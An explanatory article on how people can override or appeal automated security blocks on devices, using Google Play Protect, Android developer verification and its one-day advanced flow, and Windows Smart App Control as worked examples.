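# Contesting Automated Security Decisions Made by Devices

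## How a device refuses something, and the ways to contest it

In an automated security decision, software decides, without human review, whether a device may do what its user wants. For example, a phone may refuse to install an app, or a laptop may delete a download that a scanner classified as malware. Engineers and legislators have extended the idea to cars that would not drive for a drunk person and 3D printers that would not make gun parts. The vendor, the company that makes the device or its operating system, usually sets the security rules, which then apply to a very large number of machines that belong to other people.

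Security software can produce a false positive, which treats a harmless item or person as a threat, or a false negative, which lets a real threat through. Someone affected by a false positive has two basic ways to undo it. With an override, the person at the device sets the decision aside without asking anyone. An appeal is a request for whoever controls the decision to review and change it. Both weaken security because the developer of a harmful program can also direct users to the override button or submit an appeal.

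### From signal to notice

Google Play Protect, the malware protection on Android phones that carry Google's services, makes a good worked example. Suppose someone gets a link in a messaging app, taps it and tries to install the app behind it. (Installing an app from outside the device's official store is called sideloading.)

The phone first collects signals, the facts it will use to reach a verdict. The two relevant signals here are where the file came from and which permissions the app declares. Google's guidance for developers lists four permissions that fraudsters often abuse: receiving text messages, reading them, listening to notifications, and using the accessibility functions, which let an app read and operate the screen for a disabled user.

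Play Protect then reaches its verdict through either a fixed rule or a classifier, a program (often a trained model) that sorts items into classes such as safe and harmful. Under the fixed rule, Play Protect blocks the installation if the file arrived through a browser, a messaging app or a file manager and the app declares any of the four permissions. The rule does not estimate how likely the app is to steal money. Part of the checking happens on the phone, even offline, and part on Google's servers, according to Google's *On-device protections*. If Play Protect has no record of an app, it shows a dialog offering to send information about the app to Google for a scan before installation. Google credits machine learning with keeping the service up to date, but users cannot easily tell which verdicts came from a trained model.

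The phone then stops the installation or, if a harmful app is already there, removes or disables it. The notice comes last. Google says users usually get a notification that an app has been removed automatically. The person who tapped the link reads that the app "can request access to sensitive data" and that this can raise the risk of identity theft or fraud. The message omits where the file came from, although that was half of the rule. On other devices, a function fails without any message, and the person may well assume it is a fault.

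Vague wording makes it harder to choose the right way to contest a block. The same sentence about sensitive data also appears when a company tries to enrol a phone with a management app that Google has not approved. That block falls under a different rule and has a different remedy, because Google sends the makers of such apps to a separate approval process. In a forum post titled *Play Protect is blocking our DPC app*, a developer of one such app (a device policy controller, or DPC) complained that more than four appeals in two months had changed nothing. The account is unverified and gives only one side, but the developer may have kept appealing against one rule while another was blocking the app. The message on the screen would not have helped the developer tell which rule applied.

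Whether a rule or a classifier produced the block also affects what counts as a mistake. Let y be 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one, let x be the features that the system measures, and let p(x) be the true probability that an item with those features is harmful. The vendor picks a threshold τ and intends to block whenever p(x) > τ. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, call a decision normatively correct if it matches y, and epistemically correct if it matches what p(x) and τ require. Blocking a harmless app that reads text messages can be normatively incorrect but epistemically correct, because the proportion of harmful apps among those with the same features exceeds τ. Real systems make further errors because they use an estimate of p(x) and sometimes false values of x. Google's fixed rule in effect treats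 p(x) as above τ for every sideloaded app with even one sensitive permission.

### Override, appeal and correction

*Security Software False Positives* (2026) explains that users of Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program that comes with Windows, can in most cases "Allow" a file that Defender has wrongly detected, or exclude the file's location from scanning. The change takes effect immediately, but only on that computer, or at most on the machines that one administrator manages. Everybody else with the same file still has the same problem. Microsoft warns that every such exclusion "creates a protection gap". Excluding a folder leaves a larger gap than allowing a single file, because it also exempts any files added to the folder later.

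The owner of a device, who may not be its user, normally has the right to override its decisions. Android users can switch off some Play Protect protections in the phone's settings, but doing so to allow one app removes a check for every app. On a phone that an employer manages, the administrator can force Play Protect to stay on.

A user can instead appeal to the vendor. Anyone who thinks Defender has misjudged a file can submit it to Microsoft, which scans it immediately, passes it to its security analysts and shows the submission's progress on a status page. If the analysts agree, Microsoft removes the detection and corrects it on other computers by updating the signatures (the patterns the scanner uses to recognise malware). One Microsoft troubleshooting list labels the submission the "Solution" and the local allow rule the "Work-around". That ranking makes sense for the vendor, because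 a submission can help every customer while a local exception helps only one, but a person who needs the program the same day would prefer the local rule.

A developer has more at stake in an appeal than a user who loses one program, because the developer loses every customer whose device blocks the app. The developer also has better evidence, including the source code and an explanation of why the app needs a permission. Google takes appeals against Play Protect classifications and promises a correction "in appropriate circumstances", for example where it made an error and the app is neither harmful nor in breach of its policy on unwanted software. The appeal therefore depends on whether the app is harmful, even where the original block came from a rule that did not test for harm.

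Google asks developers to check, before they appeal, whether their app could do without the permission. An app that reads text messages only to confirm a phone number, for example, can use a narrower tool built for that. Researchers call this kind of change recourse and distinguish it from contestation. According to Freiesleben et al., a person who seeks recourse accepts the decision as correct and changes the facts, while a person who contests it believes the facts already call for a different decision. Recourse is a good outcome for a developer who asked for too much, but it doesn't help one whose screen reader for blind people can't work without the accessibility functions.

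Even a successful appeal may not change the rule that blocked the file. Clearing one file helps everyone who has it, but the next version may trip the same rule a month later. Only the vendor can correct the rule, by changing which signals count or how much they weigh, and individual complaints are some of the best evidence it has for doing so. *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) urges agencies to monitor the number and nature of challenges, since a high rate may point to a flaw that calls for redesigning or even retiring the system. Overrides could serve the same purpose if they were reported to the vendor instead of staying on one machine.

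### What a real challenge needs

Most research on contesting automated decisions has focused on loans, benefits and jobs, and little of it covers security blocks. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argued that the United States should give individuals a right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the legal principle that official power must follow fair procedure. They classify existing schemes along two axes, from precise rules to open standards and from procedure alone to substantive rights. Google's appeal is closer to the open and procedural ends, because it provides a form to fill in but its phrase "appropriate circumstances" leaves the company wide discretion over the result.

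Contesting a decision starts with notice of it. Landau and her colleagues recommend a notice detailed enough for people to understand how the system reached the decision and what they must present to contest it. Play Protect's dialog falls well short of that, though Google's separate page for developers, which sets out the rule and the permissions, comes closer. The recommendations came out of a January 2024 workshop of officials, technology companies, researchers and advocates. The workshop dealt with government decisions, where the American constitution often requires a chance to object. *Challenging the Machine*, the organisers' summary in Lawfare, recommends the same design to private companies. Their duties depend on other laws, some of which grant a right to human review.

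Contesting a decision also requires reasons, and later work has set a stricter standard for them. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability as information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. It requires only evidence strong enough to start a review, which it distinguishes from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. This seems right for devices too, because showing that a file came from a known publisher doesn't prove the file is clean, but does give an analyst good reason to check it.

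An explanation alone may not be enough to contest a decision. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five points at which a challenge can fail. The person may get no reason, get a reason but no means of testing it, have evidence but nowhere to take it, find a forum that has no standards, or win and see no correction. The paper examines 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, all coded by Stewart alone. Among the resolved cases, challengers won 1 of the 11 in which they never got access to evidence and 101 of the 109 in which they got at least partial access. Stewart attributes this gap almost certainly to selection effects and does not claim that access caused the wins. In six cases against online platforms, the challengers had full access and still lost because an American statute shields platforms from liability.

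What would good evidence look like? Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds that should move a decision maker by its own standards:

- Equally well-supported models disagree about the case. For a blocked file the nearest equivalent is a second antivirus engine that passes it, although two commercial engines may not be equally good.
- The system worked from false information, such as a wrong publisher or a permission that the app does not in fact use.
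- Relevant evidence never entered the calculation. A developer's source code would often belong here.

Popular explanation methods fall short because a statement such as "the verdict would have changed if this feature had been different" may show that the model errs on a similar case without showing that it erred in the case itself.

Security decisions raise a problem that loan decisions mostly don't. Stewart proposes letting people feed altered inputs into a system to see whether the result changes, and Huang and Grote suggest a limited number of such queries. With a malware scanner, this would let an attacker adjust a program until it passed. A vendor therefore has a legitimate reason to keep its signals secret, but Huang and Grote point out that an institution may also prefer that nobody find its errors. Outsiders can't tell which motive is behind the secrecy. Giving the whole record to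 the reviewer and only a summary to the person who appeals would partly solve this problem.

Human review here means a fresh look by a person with the authority and information to change the outcome. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) asks for guaranteed access to the record and for impartiality, which a company might approach with a separate internal appeals unit and an outside ombudsman or tribunal above it. Landau and colleagues add that the system must give the same output for the same input at the time of the challenge, which requires the operator to keep old versions. Antivirus signatures and cloud classifiers change constantly, so a reviewer who finds that a blocked file now passes cannot tell which verdict is wrong without a record of the version that blocked it. The reviewer should also hear facts that the automated process ignored, as Landau and colleagues insist for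 legal tests such as medical necessity.

Time limits matter more for devices than they might elsewhere, because the block takes effect before any review. Abiri wants short, published deadlines and argues that a lack of response should not default to denial. On a phone it does, because the app stays blocked until somebody acts. Google's developer guidance offers the appeal form but gives no time for a reply. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) includes defined timelines among the criteria in a scale for scoring systems. It also notes that some machines act faster than a person can react, so no procedure could allow a challenge in the moment.

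*Challenging the Machine* (2024), the full report of the January workshop, states that the requirements for contestability in advanced systems were not yet fully defined or put into practice. For a consumer device, the working minimum is a clear notice, a reason that someone can test, a reviewer who can change the result, and a deadline for an answer.

### How often a block is right

How much any remedy is worth depends on how many blocks are wrong, and intuition is a poor guide to that number. Precision is the share of blocks that are correct. It depends on three quantities: the detection rate s (the share of real threats that the system blocks), the false positive rate f (the share of harmless items that it blocks), and the base rate b (the share of all checked items that really are threats). Correct blocks make up s·b of everything checked, and wrong blocks make up f·(1 − b), so

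precision = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b)).

A hypothetical scanner catches 99% of threats and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless items, and 0.1% of the items it scans are threats. Out of a million items, it blocks 990 of the 1,000 threats and 4,995 of the 999,000 harmless items. About five in six of its 5,985 blocks are therefore wrong, a precision of about 16.5%, even though it misses only ten threats.

Catching every threat would raise the scanner's precision only slightly, to 16.7%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%, which would help the people it affects far more. Precision also rises steeply with the base rate. Where 1% of items are threats, the original scanner is right in two out of three blocks. This supports limiting harsh rules to risky sources, as Google does with sideloaded apps, and is a reason for caution about any device that screens everyone for something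 rare, including a car that tests every driver for alcohol.

Google says Play Protect scans 200 billion apps a day. One false alarm per billion scans would produce 200 a day, but many could be related, because the same app is on many phones and a wrong verdict on it can recur on each one. One successful appeal can correct all of these related errors and spare people who haven't yet encountered the block, while an individual override helps only the user who makes it.

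### When an override is worth allowing

Low precision is a reason to allow an override, since most people who would use it have done nothing wrong. But one threat let through may do far more harm than recovering one harmless item does good. A simple test is to allow the override if the value recovered from wrong blocks exceeds the harm from the threats it lets through.

In this example, the hypothetical scanner blocks 1,000 items, of which 835 are harmless and 165 are harmful. Recovering a harmless item is worth 20 units of any currency, and letting a harmful one through costs 2,000. People use an immediate override on 80% of the harmless items and 10% of the harmful ones, but if the override is delayed, they use it on 50% of the harmless items and 2% of the harmful ones.

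| Override | Value recovered | Harm let through | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 835 × 80% × 20 = 13,360 | 165 × 10% × 2,000 = 33,000 | −19,640 |
| Delayed | 835 × 50% × 20 = 8,350 | 165 × 2% × 2,000 = 6,600 | +1,750 |

The immediate override does more harm than good, and the delayed one is slightly better than having none. All these numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. With the same rates of use, the immediate override would be the best choice if the harm from each harmful item were below about 380, and above roughly 2,530 even the delayed one would be worse than none. The delayed override would also lose its advantage over having none if waiting reduced the value of a recovered item from 20 to 15.

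Written in general terms, with P for precision, v for the value of a harmless item, L for the loss from a harmful one, and h and t for the shares of harmless and harmful blocks that people override, the condition is

h / t > P·L / ((1 − P)·v).

In the example, the right-hand side is about 19.8. People use the immediate override 8 times as readily on harmless items as on harmful ones, and the delayed override 25 times as readily, so only the delayed one meets the condition. The result therefore depends on how well the override step separates users who know what they are installing from users whom a fraudster is guiding through the menus. Friction that discourages both groups equally does not change the ratio. A more precise scanner raises the ratio required. At 95% precision, with the same values, h would have to be more than 1,900 times t, because so few of the blocks would be mistakes.

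Every loss counts equally in the sum, no matter who bears it. If an override harms only the owner who chose it, there is a case for leaving the choice to that owner even when the total is negative. The case is weaker when the machine becomes infected and attacks other people's machines.

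## Android: malware warnings and the one-day wait to install unverified apps

An Android phone with Google's services can block an app for two reasons. Play Protect blocks apps that Google considers harmful or too risky. Developer verification, which Google is phasing in during 2026 and 2027, blocks apps that nobody has registered under a verified identity. Play Protect uses both machine learning and fixed rules, and developers can appeal its verdicts. Developer verification uses only a fixed rule, and the main remedy is an override that takes a day. This is a real example of the delayed override in the invented figures above, whose value depended on how many fraud victims the delay deterred.

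### When Play Protect warns and when it blocks

Play Protect checks each app at installation and scans the phone again from time to time, including apps that an employer's management software installed. The later scans can catch apps that Google did not recognise as harmful until after people had installed them. Google's *Policy Coverage* lists three possible responses. The phone may send a notification that leads to an uninstall button, disable the app until the user uninstalls it, or remove the app automatically. Only the notification leaves the choice with the user, and Google does not explain there how it picks among the three. If Google takes an app out of the Play Store because it may access personal information, people who already have it get only an alert and can decide whether to keep it.

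At installation, what the user can do depends on the warning. Google describes these for developers:

| Warning | Trigger | Choices for the user | Remedy for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| App blocked to protect your device | A sideloaded app declares a sensitive permission | None that continues the installation | Drop the permission or appeal |
| Harmful app blocked | Google has classed the app as malware or unwanted software | "Got it" | Fix the app or appeal |
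| App scan recommended | Play Protect has not seen the app before | Scan it or don't install it | Let Google scan it |
| Send app for security check | The app is unknown to Play Protect | Always send unknown apps, send this one, or don't send | Make the app known to Google; an appeal has no effect |
| Built for an older version of Android | The app targets a version more than two behind the phone's | "OK" | Update the app |

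The warning about an old app is the easiest to get past, because the user only has to acknowledge it. A phone running Android 13 shows it for apps that target Android 11 or earlier. The two blocks don't offer that option. Google's guidance doesn't limit the rule on sensitive permissions to particular countries, so a user anywhere who downloads a text-message app from its maker's website should expect the block. Turning off Play Protect's settings may not stop every check, because Google reserves the right to keep checking apps from other sources on the phone itself, without sending information about them to its servers.

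### An appeal without an answer

A developer who thinks Play Protect is wrong can fill in Google's *Play Protect Appeals Submission Form*. The form requires the app file's SHA-256 hash, a 64-character string computed from the file's contents. Changing a single byte changes the hash, so the reviewer knows exactly which build is in dispute. A developer who fixes a bug the next day has a file with a different hash, and Google does not state on the form whether a successful appeal covers later builds.

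On the appeal form, Google warns, "All appeal decisions are final and you will not receive a response." It also won't advise developers on whether a planned change would satisfy its rules. To find out the outcome, the developer has to keep trying to install the app. If the phone still blocks it, the developer can't tell whether Google rejected the appeal or hasn't looked at it yet. Telling developers only whether an appeal succeeded would give an attacker very little, since anyone can learn whether a file passes by trying it on a phone.

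The developer who complained of more than four failed appeals in two months asked in *Play Protect is blocking our DPC app* what a better appeal should contain. The developer says the app manages phones inside a single company, and that new phones download it from an internal server by scanning a QR code. Google had also rejected the developer's application to its partner portal, so the developer presumably could not use the separate escalation desk that the appeal form lists for partners in Google's enterprise programme.

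Other developers described similar waits in an older forum thread, *Play Protect is blocking our DPC app*, which began on 15 December 2025. One wrote that more than 200,000 company phones already ran its management app. On 7 January 2026 Google's community manager passed on the reviewers' conditions, which were that the app must be strictly for enterprise use, comply with the policy on unwanted software and not count as potentially harmful. She told the developers to request approval through the appeals form, although Google's guidance for this warning points them to an approval page. The developer who had filed four appeals may therefore have been using the right form.

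One company in the thread has a management app that restricts what staff can do on its customers' point-of-sale devices. Its customers damage devices often and set up replacements every week, and because of the silence it could not tell them when the new ones would work. On 4 February another participant was still waiting. These posts are unverified, and developers whose appeals succeeded have less reason to write, so the posts are not a reliable measure of how often appeals fail. One participant gave up on the QR code and installed the app from a laptop connected to the phone, which worked but would be a great deal of work for a company with 200,000 phones.

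### What developer verification checks

Every Android app has a package name, which identifies it, and a cryptographic signature. Adding the signature, known as code signing, shows who issued the app and that nobody has altered it since. Under developer verification, developers prove their identity to Google and register each app's package name and signing key. A system service called Android Developer Verifier checks at installation whether the app is registered. Google states in its *Frequently asked questions* that verification collects no information about what an app contains or does. The check therefore passes malware from a registered developer and fails a harmless calculator from an unregistered one.

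According to Jacobs in *Android won't kill sideloading after all*, a developer has to give Google a legal name, postal address, email address and phone number, and in some cases a government identity document. Full registration costs $25. An organisation also needs a business number from the firm Dun & Bradstreet, which is free but can take up to 28 days. Google registers most Play Store apps automatically. A developer who has lost an app's signing key cannot register the app, and a developer whose app has a package name already in use may have to choose another name or request an additional review.

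Google argues that requiring verification will slow down developers whose harmful apps it catches, because they will have to supply a new identity each time, whereas an anonymous developer can release a replacement quickly. Google also cites an internal analysis, reported by Android Authority, which found malware over 90 times more common in sideloaded apps than in Play Store apps. That figure is hard to use without the base rate. If 1 in 100,000 Play Store apps were malware, a rate 90 times higher would still leave more than 99.9% of sideloaded apps harmless. The case for verification also depends on how much more common malware is among unregistered sideloaded apps than among registered ones, which the figure doesn't measure, and on how many criminals would register.

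Registration gives developers recourse but no way to contest a decision. Google's FAQ refers developers who have difficulty to two help centres and describes no appeal for someone whose identity documents Google rejects. Users are in a weaker position because they cannot register somebody else's app. If the only developer of a useful program has lost interest in it, the program stays unregistered even if it is safe, and the people who rely on it need an override.

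### A rule that arrives in stages

In August 2025, Google (2025) announced a plan to require that, from September 2026, every app installed on a certified Android device in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore or Thailand come from a verified developer. According to 9to5Google, Google said that fraudulent apps had particularly affected these countries. Critics objected that the plan would effectively end sideloading. Google partly gave way in November 2025, promising an "advanced flow" for experienced users, and published the details on 19 March 2026.

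Google also narrowed the rule's initial scope. Since 30 September 2026 the rule has applied in the four countries only to apps from seven stores. Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) lists these as Google Play, Samsung's Galaxy Store and the stores of Honor, Oppo, Transsion, Vivo and Xiaomi. The rule does not yet cover apps that people get from other stores or sideload directly, according to Google's answers to common questions. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google will extend the rule to every country from January 2027, starting with the same seven stores and adding all other sources over several months. Google's instructions to developers and distributors give 1 March 2027 as the date for full operation, according to UA.News' *Google to begin verifying Android app developers worldwide in January 2027*.

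As of November 2026, the one-day wait does not yet apply to the case Google uses to justify it. If a fraudster in São Paulo sends a victim an unregistered app through a messaging service, the victim does not have to wait a day to install it. Play Protect's older rule should still block the app if it requests permission to read text messages.

Google says that registered apps account for over 99% of Android installs worldwide. This figure counts installs rather than apps, so a messaging app with a billion users affects it far more than a thousand small tools with a few hundred users each. In June, Google said that registered apps made up "nearly all" installs from its own store but only "a large majority" of those from elsewhere. Most people will probably never see the new screens, but 1% of a billion installs is ten million, and users of small independent stores will account for a large part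 of the installs of unregistered apps.

### The advanced flow, step by step

The advanced flow is an override rather than an appeal. Matthew Forsythe, who manages Android app safety at Google, writes in *Android developer verification* (2026) that it is meant to counter scammers who frighten people with threats of financial ruin, legal trouble or harm to a relative, and stay on the phone to coach them through the security settings. The rollout began in August 2026. The table lists the launched version's steps in the order given in Android Authority's *Google begins rolling out Android’s controversial new sideloading flow* (2026), along with the attack that Google expects each step to stop.

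| Step | Attack it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| Turn on developer mode, then the setting that allows apps from unverified developers | Accidental changes and quick one-tap bypasses under pressure |
| Authenticate with the screen lock | A change by somebody other than the phone's user |
| Confirm that nobody is applying pressure | A scammer who is coaching the user |
| Restart the phone | A remote-access session or phone call through which the scammer is watching |
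| Wait 24 hours and return to the setting | Manufactured urgency |
| Allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely | Google names none |
| Tap "Install anyway" on a warning for each app | Installing an unverified developer's app without realising it |

In the March design, the user authenticated after the restart, then confirmed the change with a fingerprint, face or PIN after the one-day wait. Placing a check after the wait makes sense against a thief or a remote operator, who would have to get past the lock when the permission takes effect. But none of these checks helps against the main threat, because a coached victim can pass them.

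The question about coaching has a similar weakness. *Take a look* (Simons, 2026) describes a screenshot in which the phone asks whether somebody told the user to allow sideloading. Anyone who can talk a victim through developer mode can also tell them which answer to give. The question may still help someone who doesn't yet know that the fraud works this way, and answering it takes an honest user a few seconds.

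The restart forces the scammer to call again, but a frightened victim may well pick up. The one-day wait gives the victim time to mention the call to a relative, ring the bank on its published number or calm down. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 victims would all have installed the app during the first call, but only 30 still obey the next day. The scammer then needs up to 200 calls for 30 installations, instead of 100 calls for 100. The wait could therefore make fraud less profitable even if many victims still install the app.

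How much the one-day wait hinders a scammer depends on the type of fraud. A threat of arrest within the hour is hard to sustain for 24 hours, but a false romance or investment scheme runs for weeks and can easily absorb a day's delay. A scammer can also switch to a method that needs no unregistered app, such as persuading the victim to install an ordinary remote-control app from the Play Store.

The choice between seven days and indefinite permission may matter as much as the wait. The normal rule returns after seven days, but a user with indefinite permission sees only one warning with an "Install anyway" button, the quick bypass that the earlier steps were meant to prevent. Google's treatment of updates pushes people towards the indefinite option, because unregistered apps can no longer receive normal updates once the permission ends. A user who switches the permission off has ten minutes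 to switch it back on before having to wait another day. Anyone who uses even one unregistered app therefore has a good reason to leave the protection off permanently, including people who might later fall for a scam.

### No measured effect on fraud yet

No one appears to have published a measurement of the flow's effect on fraud, which isn't surprising, since direct sideloads remain outside the rule. Forsythe cites a survey by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an industry group, in which 57% of adults reported a scam in the past year, with worldwide losses of $442 billion. The survey covers scams in general, so these figures are weak evidence of how much people lose through sideloaded apps, and even weaker evidence of how much of that loss a one-day wait would prevent.

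After the March announcement, 79% of the more than 7,300 respondents to an Android Authority poll thought that the rules hurt Android's openness or that the approach was overkill. The site's readers are Android enthusiasts, the people most likely to sideload and perhaps the least likely to fall for a phone scammer, so the poll is good evidence of the flow's drawbacks but poor evidence of its benefit.

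Google could count how many people begin the flow and never return after the wait, but that count would mix victims who reconsidered with honest users who gave up. In the earlier test of whether an override is worth allowing, the first group lowers t and the second lowers h. Telling them apart would require a follow-up, such as surveying a sample of those who dropped out, or comparing banks' records of fraud through sideloaded apps before and after the rule reaches direct downloads.

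### Installing from a computer, and sharing with a few people

Some installations require neither registration nor the wait. The most important exemption is for the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a developer tool that installs apps on a phone from a connected computer. Google exempts ADB so that developers can test unfinished apps, but it works equally well for hobbyists installing programs they have modified for personal use. No ADB command shortens the advanced flow's 24-hour wait.

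As an override, ADB separates experienced users from victims of phone scams fairly well. It requires a computer, a change to the phone's settings and some idea of what a command does, which most victims lack. It is less effective against a scammer who already controls the victim's computer remotely, as many who pose as technical support do, because the victim then only has to plug in the phone and approve the connection. It is unknown whether criminals will use this method, but they will have more reason to once the one-day wait is in force everywhere.

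Google exempts apps that a company distributes through its own store to phones it manages, reasoning that an administrator has already vetted them. Developers in countries under sanctions, who might be unable to register, are also exempt from the check. Google concedes that users there will not have this protection.

Google offers students and hobbyists limited distribution accounts, which require neither a fee nor an identity document. These accounts became available in August 2026 with a cap of 20 devices, which Google has since raised to 50. Each recipient must accept an invitation from the developer. Fifty devices are enough for a class, a family or a small club, but a developer whose app exceeds the cap must register in full or send every further user through the advanced flow. Developers can convert a limited account to a full one, but not the reverse.

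### The objections and Google's replies

The loudest opposition has come from open-source developers. F-Droid, an alternative app store, has called the requirement an "existential" threat. According to Hauck's *F-Droid vor dem Aus*, the store carries around 4,600 non-commercial open-source apps. Volunteers write these apps, and F-Droid can't make each of them show Google an identity document. Google replies that registered apps will install as before, whichever store they come from, and it has published a guide to registering open-source apps. This answers the charge that Google is banning rival stores, but F-Droid's catalogue will still depend on thousands of people registering with a company that many F-Droid users are trying to avoid.

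Keep Android Open, a campaign against the requirement, argues that people who bought a phone as an open device should not need Google's permission to run software on it. Cybernews' *Users accuse Google of trying to make Android more like iOS* reports that a petition making the same argument had over 318,500 signatures by November 2026. The campaign overstates its case when it warns that there will be "no opt-out", and its claim that the advanced flow existed only as a blog post and mock-ups has been out of date since August. But its complaint about the difficulty of opting out is fair. It counts nine steps and a day's wait, and argues that Google designed the process so that almost nobody would finish it. Google says the added difficulty is meant to stop scammers. Both could be right, since steps that deter scam victims will also deter some other owners. Only completion figures could show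 the proportion of each.

Keep Android Open also points out that criminals can register. Google doesn't dispute this, but argues that a criminal it has caught will need a new identity for the next app. How much verification helps therefore depends on the price of a new identity, and neither side offers evidence on that. If a gang can buy a stolen passport scan or pay a stranger to register for less than one victim's savings, verification will slow it down only slightly. If Google's checks catch most such attempts, the gang will lose much of its ability to replace apps overnight.

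Anonymity is harder to reconcile with the rule. Some developers have reason to hide from a government, for instance because they write tools for whistleblowers or activists, and the campaign fears that Google would give in to official demands to remove apps. Google replies that these developers can use a limited account or rely on users who have activated the advanced flow. But a limited account allows an app to reach only 50 devices, and the advanced flow makes every user of an anti-censorship tool go through several warnings and wait a day, possibly when they need the tool urgently. The phone cannot distinguish this real urgency from the urgency a scammer invents.

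Hobbyists object to the $25 fee. Cybernews' *Android developers outraged* quotes one developer of a free app who called it a "tax to Google". Google says the money helps cover administration and points to the free limited account. Others have asked why the rule should block updates to an app that is already on the phone and works well. Mishaal Rahman, who handles community relations for Android at Google, answered that an app from before the rule could later receive a malicious update. That is a real risk, but blocking updates also blocks security fixes, so a user who doesn't complete the flow keeps the old version with any flaws it has.

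Liduma (2026), in *What Triggers the Gate*, argues that the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates very large platforms, lets users turn on a check of this kind but does not let Google turn it on for them.

Google delivers the advanced flow through Google Play Services, which it updates separately from the operating system. Google says this keeps security consistent across phones of different makes and ages. Google has promised that sideloading will stay, but Keep Android Open notes that this arrangement also lets the company lengthen the wait or withdraw the flow without the owner's consent.

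## Windows Smart App Control: blocking with no exception for a single app

Smart App Control is a Windows 11 feature that stops untrusted software from running. Microsoft launched it in September 2022 for individuals and small businesses. It has no button to allow a single blocked app, unlike Android's advanced flow, which ends with an "Install anyway" button for each unregistered app. Someone who needs a blocked program must either wait for the developer to fix it or turn off protection for every program on the PC.

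### How Windows decides

Microsoft's *Smart App Control Frequently Asked Questions* describes two checks that Windows makes when a program starts. Windows first checks the program with Microsoft's cloud service. It runs the program if the service confidently predicts that it is safe, and blocks it if the service considers it malicious or potentially unwanted. If the service can't make a confident prediction either way, Windows checks for a valid signature and runs the program only if it has one.

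The prediction comes from a trained model. Microsoft said at launch that the model drew on the 43 trillion security signals the company gathered each day. The signature check is a fixed rule. An unsigned program with millions of users can therefore pass because of its reputation, while an unsigned tool with a few dozen users will probably fail both checks.

Microsoft's descriptions conflict on whether Windows blocks signed programs that the cloud service rates as unsafe. The FAQ implies that it does. In its guidance for developers, Microsoft says that Windows blocks unsafe files "unless" they carry a trusted signature. According to *Smart App Control* (2026), a post on text/plain, the personal blog of a Microsoft Defender employee, Windows consults the cloud service only about unsigned files. If the FAQ is right, a developer whose signed program is rated unsafe can't rely on the signature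 and has to get Microsoft to change the rating.

Smart App Control accepts a signature only if its certificate comes from an authority in Microsoft's Trusted Root Program. The owner of a PC can tell Windows to trust another authority, but Smart App Control ignores that choice, as text/plain explains.

### A trial period that selects the users

Smart App Control starts in evaluation mode, watching what runs on the PC without blocking anything. This lasts roughly a week, according to Windows Latest's *Smart App Control finally lets you turn it off* (2025). If Windows finds that the feature would rarely interfere with the user's work, it turns blocking on. If the user often runs unusual software of the kind developers and corporate staff need, Windows turns the feature off. Microsoft also disables it on company-managed PCs.

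Evaluation mode reduces false positives by excluding the people who would encounter the most of them, without making the model more accurate. But the evaluation covers only the software in use at the time. Someone who takes up video streaming six months later may need several small tools that never ran during the evaluation. Repeating it would require resetting or reinstalling Windows, according to Microsoft's *App & browser control in the Windows Security App*.

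### One unsigned file can stop a program

A typical program consists of many files, including libraries of shared code (DLLs) that it loads while running. Smart App Control checks each file, so a signed installer does not exempt the unsigned files it unpacks. Microsoft's *Smart App Control has blocked part of this app* compares an unsigned file to a guest whom an invited visitor brings into a secure area. The guest still needs checking, even if the visitor is trustworthy.

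Microsoft says that when Smart App Control blocks one of a program's files, the rest of the program may continue to work. The user may lose only one feature if the blocked file is a plug-in, but if the program needs the file to start, the user can't use the program at all.

On 10 April 2026, the software company Venn received several reports that Smart App Control was blocking its Workplace app for some Windows users. Venn's *Windows Smart App Control Blocking Access to Workplace for Some Users* (2026) attributes the block to several unsigned files, which are common in third-party libraries and in libraries generated by development tools. Venn signed the files, changed its build process so that later versions would also be fully signed, and released the fix on 27 April. Until then, it recommended that affected users turn Smart App Control off.

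The block was a false positive in the sense that Workplace was harmless, but Windows had applied its rule correctly. Venn therefore had nothing to appeal and used recourse instead, changing the files to satisfy the rule. That took 17 days, during which any customer who followed Venn's advice also went without Smart App Control's protection for all other software.

When Windows blocks part of a program, the notice helps somewhat with diagnosis, because "Learn more" shows which file caused the problem. The user can also find the entry later in the protection history. Someone who starts an unknown program from a command prompt, however, gets an error that mentions "Device Guard policy", a term few home users would connect with Smart App Control.

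### Switching everything off to run one program

According to the technology site Petri, the notice that appears when Smart App Control blocks a whole program has three buttons: "Ok", "Send feedback" and "Get Apps from Store". None of them runs the program. Microsoft says in its FAQ that there is "currently no way to bypass Smart App Control protection for individual apps". It suggests switching the feature off or, "better yet", asking the developer to sign the program.

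The FAQ gives no reason for refusing exceptions. They seem technically possible, because companies can adapt the same policy to their own needs with a related product, App Control for Business. Microsoft's *Application Control for Windows* lists the Pro, Enterprise and Education editions of Windows as supporting that product, but not Home. One plausible reason for the refusal is that fraudsters could coach victims into allowing a harmful app. Another is that users who can't bypass a block will put more pressure on developers to sign their software.

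Some downloaded files have a partial exception. As of April 2026, a separate fixed rule blocked 40 file types, including scripts, shortcuts and disk images, if they came from an untrusted source. Windows recognises these files by the Mark of the Web, a label for downloads. This block has no override button either, but according to text/plain, a user who trusts the file can remove the label. Removing it doesn't unblock an unknown, unsigned program, because Windows checks a program's signature wherever it came from.

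Because Smart App Control can't make an exception for a single program, a user who turns it off to run one program also takes on more risk from other software. Suppose that 5% of blocked programs of some kind are harmful and that an infection causes a loss of 2,000 units, so that allowing one such program causes an average loss of 100. Suppose also that leaving Smart App Control off for a year adds 240 in expected losses from other software. An exception would be worthwhile for anyone who valued the program at more than 100, but turning the protection off for a year is worthwhile only for someone who values it at more than 340. A user who values the program at 200 therefore goes without it, even though an exception would have been worthwhile. A user who values it at 500 turns the protection off and takes on the extra 240 in expected losses from other software.

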